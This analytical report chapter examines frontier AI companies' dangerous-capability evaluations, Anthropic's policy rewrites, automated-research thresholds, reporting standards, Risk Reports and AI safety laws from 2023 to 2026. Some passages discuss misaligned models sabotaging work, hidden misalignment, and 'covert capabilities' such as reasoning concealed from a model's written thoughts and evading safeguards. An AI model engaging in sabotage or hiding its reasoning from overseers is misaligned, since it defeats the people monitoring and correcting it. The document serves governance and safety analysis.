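Within about three months, three companies had announced that a model might be dangerous in biology without concluding that it was. This looks like a new convention, but it probably didn't spread mainly by copying. The companies were using some of the same virology questions, their models were improving at about the same time, and each had run out of easy tests that its model failed. Anthropic's policy and launch gave the others an example of how to respond, but they would have needed similar wording anyway.

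Adding safeguards before there is proof of danger is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic and the safeguards cause little inconvenience. Filters that block a narrow class of weapons questions, for example, barely affect most users. But once a company has added the safeguards, a more conclusive study would rarely change what it does next, so it has less reason to fund one. It can keep saying of the danger that it "cannot rule it out" for years. Anthropic observed that its internal uncertainty became "a weak external case" for asking other companies or governments to act.

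A precautionary label also reduces risk only to the extent that the safeguards behind it work. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that the classifiers were inactive for these chats over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and lowered the verdict it had given in February. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but a reader of the ASL-3 announcement would not have guessed that so much use lacked the main protection.

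### The stronger biology studies

Better evidence did arrive during the same period. It came in three forms, each closer to actual laboratory work than the last.

SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and most of the answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen for their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts. The human average was low partly because a person had to identify every correct statement in a list to get any credit.

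This test corrected a major fault in OpenAI's 2024 evidence, which lacked a human score for one of its three tests. With an expert score for comparison, nobody could present 44% as a failure. But the experts already had laboratories, training and the ability to recognise a bad answer. A model that outscores them may still be of limited use to someone who doesn't know which questions to ask.

The UK AI Security Institute studied people instead of models alone. This was the study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this figure is not an uplift of 4.7 in the sense Anthropic used for its trial. What it implies depends on how well the internet group did:

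| Internet group's success rate | Success rate with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 25% | 61% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The same odds ratio could therefore be above or below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. Either way, it is much stronger evidence of help with planning than the 2024 studies produced.

In the third study, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks from June to August 2025 that together resembled the work of building a virus from genetic material, using harmless stand-ins. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

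The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have somewhat lowered a novice's chance of success on a single task, had no effect on it, or more than doubled it.

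The main result is only partly reassuring, because so few people in either group finished. With about 76 people per group and a baseline of 6.6%, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if models raised completion to about 22%, more than three times the baseline. If models had raised completion by a factor of 2.8, the trial would have failed to detect it roughly 40% of the time. Small gains can also compound over a long process. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three stages, the overall uplift would be about 2.7. The completion figures show no sign of this, but with only four people finishing in the group with models and five in the group without, they can't rule it out.

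These results are fairly consistent with one another if practical skill is a real obstacle. A model can answer virology questions better than a virologist and help a beginner write a much better plan, but the beginner's cells may still die. That would support OpenAI's suspicion in 2024 that attackers lack laboratory skill more than information. The trial cannot distinguish this explanation from another, that the novices did not yet know how to get good help from the models. If the second explanation is right, the obstacle might shrink as people gain experience or as models become able to watch the work and correct it.

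The study also described models that had been overtaken by the time it came out in early 2026. Recruiting people, growing cells and analysing the results takes most of a year, and companies were releasing stronger models every few months. Anthropic, which supported an extensive laboratory trial, also complained about how long such studies take. The delay weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. If an older model had clearly helped novices, a newer one almost certainly would too, but a finding that the older model did not help is much weaker evidence about its successor.

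One remedy is to keep the laboratory, tasks and trained staff in place and repeat the same trial with each new generation of models. Results would still arrive late, but a series of them would show whether the gap between planning and doing was closing. A company could then use the trend when deciding about a model not yet tested in the laboratory.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy again on 24 February 2026. Its explanation began with biology, where it said models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory work had not settled the question.

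This ambiguity was harder to tolerate because governments had moved slowly and the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic's example was SL5, RAND's highest security level for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND had judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

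Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected that as contrary to the policy's purpose. Instead it stopped listing the exact safeguards for future levels, which it now considered too rigid, and described the argument a developer should be able to make about each danger. It also separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4, sets these out side by side:

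| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
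| Sabotage by a misaligned model with sensitive access | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Argue convincingly that models will not carry out sabotage with lasting, catastrophic effects |
| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, record and monitor critical development work, and test models' alignment | Argue convincingly that the system is safe even from state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

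Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), pointed out that some of Anthropic's commitments still apply whatever its competitors do, including the ASL-3 protections for biology. The table shows that those commitments are uneven, and that the gap between the two columns widens as the abilities become more dangerous. Anthropic promises a definite level of protection against the danger it already knows how to handle. For sabotage it mainly promises to report, and for automated research it promises to pursue a set of projects.

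Part of the promise to delay remained. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own protections are weaker. Neither rule applies in the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. If Anthropic then justifies going ahead mainly by the risk that other companies already impose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

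The baseline also changed. The old policy required Anthropic to judge whether its models were acceptably safe in themselves, while the new one allows it to consider how much risk they add to a world that already contains other companies' models, a comparison the 2023 policy had ruled out. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

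### Commitment or flexibility

The best-known defence of the rewrite came from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he anticipated that people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

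They had good reason to think so, because the 2024 policy opened by describing itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standards even with interim measures, the policy called for withdrawing the model from use or, for a failure of security, deleting its weights. These rules still mattered while they were in force, but Anthropic's right to amend them made them weakest when it would have to give up the most to follow them.

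The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the sharpest critics, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He thought the company had basically given up on hard barriers to release in the new version and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself, though he credited it with saying so openly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that making unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

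Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. As Anthropic argues, a promise to pause regardless of what competitors do could make the world less safe if pausing would only let a less careful company take the lead. That depends on how much less careful the others are and how long a pause would last, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. Mowshowitz questions how much people can rely on a promise if the company can withdraw it for a good reason. Employees, customers and legislators who treated the old policy as binding would have made different plans if they had known it was closer to a statement of intent.

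The rewrite also supports a less charitable reading of path dependence. Anthropic, which started the practice, had hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that governments would then make the standard binding. Companies copied the thresholds and the general form. But when the more demanding requirements were close, Anthropic found that too few others had committed to them for it to continue alone.

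### Two more thresholds in 2026

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. It now assesses whether a team with millions of dollars and recently trained PhDs could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, a fixed baseline like the one OpenAI had chosen for beginners.

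It then concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace such specialists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that this finding relied heavily on labour-intensive tests with human experts. The newest automated test that MCNAIR knew of for this threshold dated from the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Question sets had become too easy to measure how much a model helps beginners, and testers had few for the higher threshold to begin with.

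The threshold for automated AI research caused more trouble. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. The model did too well on most of the autonomy tests for those tests to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim.

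Anthropic redefined the threshold in April and again in July. One way to meet it now is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress makes training 9 times more effective, so a year at double the pace would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9), because the gains multiply. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

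Under the July revision, the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of AI improving itself at an accelerating rate, rather than steady progress. The clarification is defensible, but it took effect on 8 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

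The disagreement was over a very small difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the same report. In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 gives 76-fold progress in a year, and an acceleration of 2 gives 81-fold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

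A later and broader study by METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the same example, those limits correspond to 17-fold and 729-fold progress. An estimate this rough cannot show whether a company is just above or just below 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily improve on the estimate.

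Anthropic had faced the same ambiguity in biology, but its rule for handling it had since changed. The 2024 policy required the next safeguards if Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met when Anthropic determines that it is. METR's finding that a crossing was "plausible" would probably have been enough to require the next safeguards under the 2024 policy, but it was not binding under version 3.4.

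Zinner reported that Anthropic told US regulators in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. Deciding on expectations avoids the delay that spoiled the laboratory trial, since an acceleration can be confirmed only after it has happened. The decision also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep moving this threshold to avoid reaching it. But Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, or how much faster it expected them to make progress.

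At the end of the month, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Those who share Karnofsky's view can cite the delay as a sign that a company may slow down without a strict rule. But Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the reasons for it, and the policy gave outsiders no way to judge whether six weeks was enough.

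## How results are reported, from system cards to risk reports, 2023–2026

Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from documents that companies write about their own models. The most common is the system card, whose form is older than dangerous-capability testing. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each trained model, giving its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. One of their examples, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, showed whether the program worked as well on older faces as on younger ones.

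OpenAI adapted the idea for GPT-4 in March 2023, calling the document a system card because it also covered the usage rules and monitoring around the model. OpenAI included ARC's conclusion that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, but gave no score or threshold. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy by the time it released Claude 3 in March 2024, so it could compare results with thresholds. Claude 3 Opus had not reached even the most cautious thresholds in biology.

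Developers still write these documents themselves and publish them at release, choosing which scores to include and adding a short overall judgement. This approach suits a risk assessment less well than it suited a smile detector, whose users needed the information when they chose the product and whose makers knew it best. Readers of a risk assessment see the evidence only after the company has decided to release the model, and they can't tell which tests it ran but left out. A model that only the company's own staff use may have no card. Ho and Berg noted in their review for the research organisation Epoch AI that companies also have a reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result can delay their work.

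### What a reader needs to judge one result

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, shows how much a reader needs to know. Anthropic described its biology tests in more detail than any other company did, and its account still left questions open:

| What a reader needs | What Anthropic published | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sample material | The task, but not the scoring rubric | What does a plan that scores 63% contain? |
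| Model version | Opus 4 without safeguards | None of importance |
| Elicitation | A research tool, long reasoning and up to two days | How much more would a practised user get? |
| Human comparison | An internet-only group that averaged 25% | What is the highest possible score? |
| Uncertainty | Plus or minus 13 points on each average | How uncertain is the ratio between them? |
| The score that would have changed the decision | Uplift thresholds of 2.8 and 5 | Why did a result below 2.8 not settle the matter? |

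The oddest gap concerns the scale. The upper threshold implied a score of 125%. If the maximum was 100%, uplift could not have exceeded 4, so no result could have reached that threshold.

Anthropic also mentioned a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg guessed that this was the gain divided by the score with the model, since (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. It could also be the gain itself. With a baseline of 20%, a fivefold uplift gives a score of exactly 100%, which is a gain of 80 percentage points, or 0.8. Anthropic may have set the threshold expecting the internet group to score 20%, then kept it when the group scored 25%. One sentence explaining the scale would have settled this, and it seems unlikely to have helped anyone make a weapon.

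Anthropic gave a margin of error for each group's average, but its thresholds applied to the ratio. If the margins are independent 95% intervals, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. That range includes both acceptable and unacceptable results by Anthropic's standards.

Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards even though the measured uplift was below 2.8, so 2.8 was not the threshold in practice. A reader cannot work out what uplift would have kept Opus 4 at ASL-2, or how much weight Anthropic gave this trial compared with its other biology tests.

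### Eight companies in June 2025

Ho and Berg examined what eight companies had published about biology tests of their latest models. They used "benchmark" for a set of closed questions that a program grades:

| Company | Biology tests reported | Benchmarks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | 10 | 4 |
| OpenAI (o3 and o4-mini) | 4 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5 | 4 |
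| Meta (Llama 4) | Some, with almost no detail | Unknown |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None | None |

The shares of 40%, 50% and 80% are therefore based on very few tests. The difference between the companies at the top and bottom of the table matters more. xAI had written in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biology tests, but it had not published whether it ran them. An outsider could not tell whether the last four companies had tested without reporting it or had not tested at all.

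Anthropic's reporting grew from several paragraphs on two or three biology tests for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4, but OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was considerably shorter than its sections for the earlier o1 and o3-mini. Only Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests.

The variety also makes companies hard to compare. Nobody outside the companies knew how o4-mini would do in Anthropic's acquisition trial, although it was about as capable overall as Opus 4. Public benchmarks are the main exception, and Ho and Berg suggested this as one reason companies kept reporting them after models had beaten the experts. Easy comparison with past scores is the kind of advantage Arthur described in his model.

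Published details let outsiders catch mistakes. Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, meaning that models had become too good for it to distinguish between them, because Claude had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg pointed out that even the best model scored only 44%, so there was still plenty of room for higher scores. They could correct this only because the test's makers had published its scores.

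### The STREAM standard

Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's evidence on o1-preview in 2024, turned his complaints into a checklist. The checklist became the basis for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The team compared the standard to the guidelines medical researchers follow when reporting clinical trials. They also cited the case of the drug company Merck, which hid worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

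STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat:** what danger the test concerns, which scores would rule an ability in or out, and a sample question with its answer.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, and how far graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, its safeguards during the test, and the methods used to bring out its ability.
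- **Performance:** average or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people did and who they were, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, the time allowed for studying the results, and any notable disagreements.

Some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet more than 23 criteria. For example, a company describes either its human graders or its automatic grader. A report gets a full point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only the criterion's stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, because readers may overlook details in a separate paper.

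STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company could earn every point by perfectly describing a useless test. The standard does not cover trials with people, such as Anthropic's acquisition trial, although its criteria include counterparts to nearly every question in the first table above.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from the spring of 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time:

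| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met for a test | 11 of 20 on one, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Human score for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question for any test | No | No | No |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 had been at least partly met by one or more companies, and eight of those had been fully met. A hypothetical report that matched the best practice on every criterion would therefore score 12 out of 23, or 52%. Each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others, much as Stelling and colleagues found for safety frameworks.

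No company met the other seven criteria, which include providing a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. These are the details a reader most needs when a company uses a low score as evidence of safety.

In one of the examples, a small omission hid an improvement between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. This was not concealment, because OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio, which made the test, recommended the harder one only after OpenAI's report. But most readers could not have guessed that a different format would show an improvement.

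Reed and colleagues also added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, which had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro then appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and perhaps match them on the rest. Reed and colleagues disclosed that this comparison had its own flaw, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

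All three had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people score most tests independently and by asking the companies for corrections. The documents they judged predate STREAM, so the scores cannot show whether companies later adopted it. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise with newer models.

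The AI research section of the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 meets part of the STREAM reporting standard. METR (2026) drafted a summary for the card that lists the main evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic staff member and a few tests that METR ran itself. METR also disclosed that it had ten business days of access and could see the model's reasoning. These details let readers judge how thorough the work was. However, readers can't use them to judge how well the card reports on biology, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

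### Reasons to withhold detail

An attacker can learn something from a question about how to make a virus more dangerous, even without the answer, and a full list of a model's scores could show where the model would help them most. Published questions can also leak into the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory.

Both concerns justify keeping most of a test private, but they are weaker reasons for withholding every question. OpenAI published partly blacked-out questions in its 2024 biology study. One of Anthropic's private tests for Opus 4 had 33 questions on bioweapons, so one leaked question could raise a later score by at most about three percentage points. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company show any details too dangerous to print to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's confirmation. STREAM then gives the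 company credit for those details.

Neither danger explains why a company would leave out the number of questions, the answer format, the margin of error or the range of a scale. Google DeepMind could have added expert scores from papers that were already public. Companies have more reason to withhold their elicitation methods, because good ones may help attackers and are worth money to competitors. Companies may also have good reasons not to commit to one score. Reed and colleagues therefore asked only for an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk. OpenAI already had such a set for internal use.

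Many of the simpler omissions may be due to haste, since several teams usually contribute to a system card and have to finish it by a release date. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to meet, and they provided a three-page template.

Companies also withhold detail because of competition. Anthropic redacted much of the October 2026 assessment of its research, and METR quotes the company's explanation that this was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that fears a race has both safety and commercial reasons to do this, and a reader can't tell which reason decided it.

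### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In 2025 Anthropic began to separate its risk assessments from its releases. That summer it wrote a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, arguing that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic called it a "risk report" to make clear that it was not claiming to have met a preset level of risk. Anthropic shared the full and redacted drafts with METR, whose *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) followed in October.

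Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must describe the threats, its evidence about each model, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The report also covers models that only staff use, if they are significantly riskier than models in earlier reports. Anthropic must include important cases in which its safeguards fell short of its earlier descriptions, and it must disclose every redaction.

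These rules changed what outsiders learned. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed the 11-month gap in its biology filters for contractors and an internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as Constantin reported. Most of this would have had no obvious place in a system card for a newly released model. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the format, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose.

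The report is also organised differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, with supporting claims beneath some of them. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment that it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, the expected harm is

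chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. The parts also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning that does not appear in their written thoughts. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong.

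An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose that if the models lack covert capabilities, there is a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and safeguards miss 10% of the harm, which multiply to 0.1%. If the models have covert capabilities, suppose the figures are 20% and 80%, which multiply to 16%. If there is a 5% chance that they have such capabilities, the overall figure is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 16%, or about 0.9%. About 90% of that figure comes from the unlikely case in which the models have covert capabilities. The numbered format makes it easier to find the claim the conclusion depends on, but it doesn't provide better evidence for it.

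### Who checks a Risk Report?

Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have relevant experience and no financial interest in Anthropic, and it lets them publish anything that is not confidential. But a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to have crossed its threshold for automated research, and only if redactions stop readers from assessing the conclusions. The requirement therefore depends partly on a judgement that the reviewers would be checking, and METR had doubts about that judgement in the August report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of that report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not.

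Anthropic arranged reviews anyway, on varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Anthropic could veto entirely or cut in part. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had seen only the internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning much better than its facts. For its two reviews in November, METR had wide access to private data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from those reviews, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information.

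An earlier review shows most clearly whether the format has changed the evidence. The February report's conclusion on automated research relied on a survey of 16 staff members. METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size, wording and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 people had said no and were a random sample, up to 17% of similar staff might have said yes. METR wrote that, with the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

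Anthropic's policy allowed such a small survey because it lists the subjects that a Risk Report must cover but does not set a sample size, a standard of elicitation or a test that a model must fail. Publishing the argument let METR identify the faults, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR was more favourable about a separate report on sabotage, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. The quality of the evidence still varied from one subject to another, as it had in system cards.

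METR has also written an assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger that AI agents might act on their own inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The report departs further from the model card than Anthropic's format does, because an outside body chose what to include and applied the same questions to all four companies. However, it was a pilot and depended on the companies' cooperation.

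### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI took up the safety case, a format already used by builders of aircraft and nuclear plants. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because models develop unexpected abilities as they improve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and extended the approach from training to release, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before it reaches the public.

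The main change is timing. A system card appears after the company has made its decision, while OpenAI's documents are supposed to come before each step. This could give a reviewer the chance to stop a step, if the reviewer is independent enough to try. The September guidelines also call for different evidence. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations, so they are mostly about whether OpenAI can contain and control a model, and less about what the model can do.

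That evidence is useful once a company can no longer show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. The company also has to measure those abilities, because how strong the safeguards need to be depends on what the model could do without them. For biological weapons, a safety case or a Risk Report would still have to draw on the question sets and small trials that companies already describe in their system cards.

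## From company practice to law and official standards, 2023–2026

Companies began publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the European Union and three American states called for similar documents in laws and an official code, and legislators acknowledged that the idea came from the companies. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describes frameworks in its findings as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. New York's legislature later repeated the sentence almost word for word.

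The EU began with broader wording. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them by methods that reflect the state of the art. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, explains that the EU had to choose between specific rules, which go out of date, and vague ones, which leave companies unsure what to do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. A company can sign it to help show that it is meeting the Act, or show this in some other way.

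Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, and Markus Anderljung, who was vice-chair of another, had both co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in 2023.

### A minimum standard, or the company's own

The three state laws share most of their text, so the main contrast is between them and the Code:

| | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers based on ability for the main risks, at least one of them above the model's current level | Whatever the company defines |
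| Quality of tests | "At least state-of-the-art", with some open-ended testing | No minimum |
| Elicitation | Assess the model "fully elicited" and leave a margin in case testers missed something | Not mentioned |
| Outside evaluators | Required before release, with exceptions, and given free access afterwards | The company explains how it uses them, if it does |
| Reporting | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office before release | A public summary by the time of release; a system card is enough |
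| Audit | The company reviews its own framework at least once a year | Independent and yearly in Illinois from 2028; none in the other two |

The Code sets a loosely worded minimum standard of evidence. The state laws mainly require a large company to publish a framework setting its own standard, and to follow it. In California, a company that breaks its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, and New York also requires the company to describe its framework "in detail".

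Suppose a company's framework promises one multiple-choice test per model and treats any score below 99% as safe. If the company published this framework, followed it and misled nobody, it would probably comply with the law in all three states. The publication requirement is partly meant to let customers and journalists object, but the states' attorneys general would have little to enforce. In the EU, the same company would have to explain to the AI Office why its test was state of the art and what margin for error it had allowed.

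Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A company can easily break a rule such as "one success in ten tries passes a task", and a prosecutor can easily prove that it did. Neither is easy with a promise of "significant effort". Anthropic's elicitation promises did become vaguer, but the company dropped its 1% figure almost a year before SB 53 passed, so the law cannot be the reason for that change.

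Illinois requires an audit, which the other two states do not. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, the auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and may see unredacted documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between the three laws. But the audit covers compliance with the law's framework and reporting rules, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran a test as promised even if the test was useless. Audits are better suited to finding lapses. An auditor might find a gap like the 11 months in which Anthropic's biology filters were off for contractors, if the company's framework had promised those filters.

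The Code's strictest requirements concern reporting. Companies must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, describe how they elicited the model's abilities, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would fail. Reed and colleagues had found neither sample questions nor such conditions in the leading companies' public reports, so on these points the Code requires more than those companies were publishing. However, this information goes to the AI Office, and the public may see much less of it.

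The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) also left out key performance indicators, which would have given officials set measures of whether a company was keeping its commitments. It says that readers should not expect any in the final version, and that the reporting duties were strengthened instead. Much now depends on how the AI Office interprets words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art".

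### What reached the statute books

All three state laws now include the comparison with internet search. They define catastrophic risk partly as a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but exclude information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Availability from another company's chatbot therefore doesn't qualify information for the exclusion. The footnote to Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly ruled out other chatbots as the basis for comparison. The laws don't fix a year for the comparison, so the baseline changes as more material appears online.

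The exclusion covers information available elsewhere in a similar form, but the later biology studies examined how models help people. Suppose a model collects public facts, puts them in order and works out why a beginner's cells keep dying. A court might well decide that the exclusion doesn't apply, since no website had answered that beginner's question. But a company could also cite the exclusion to justify testing only whether its model reveals unpublished facts, which would miss most of what worried biosecurity researchers.

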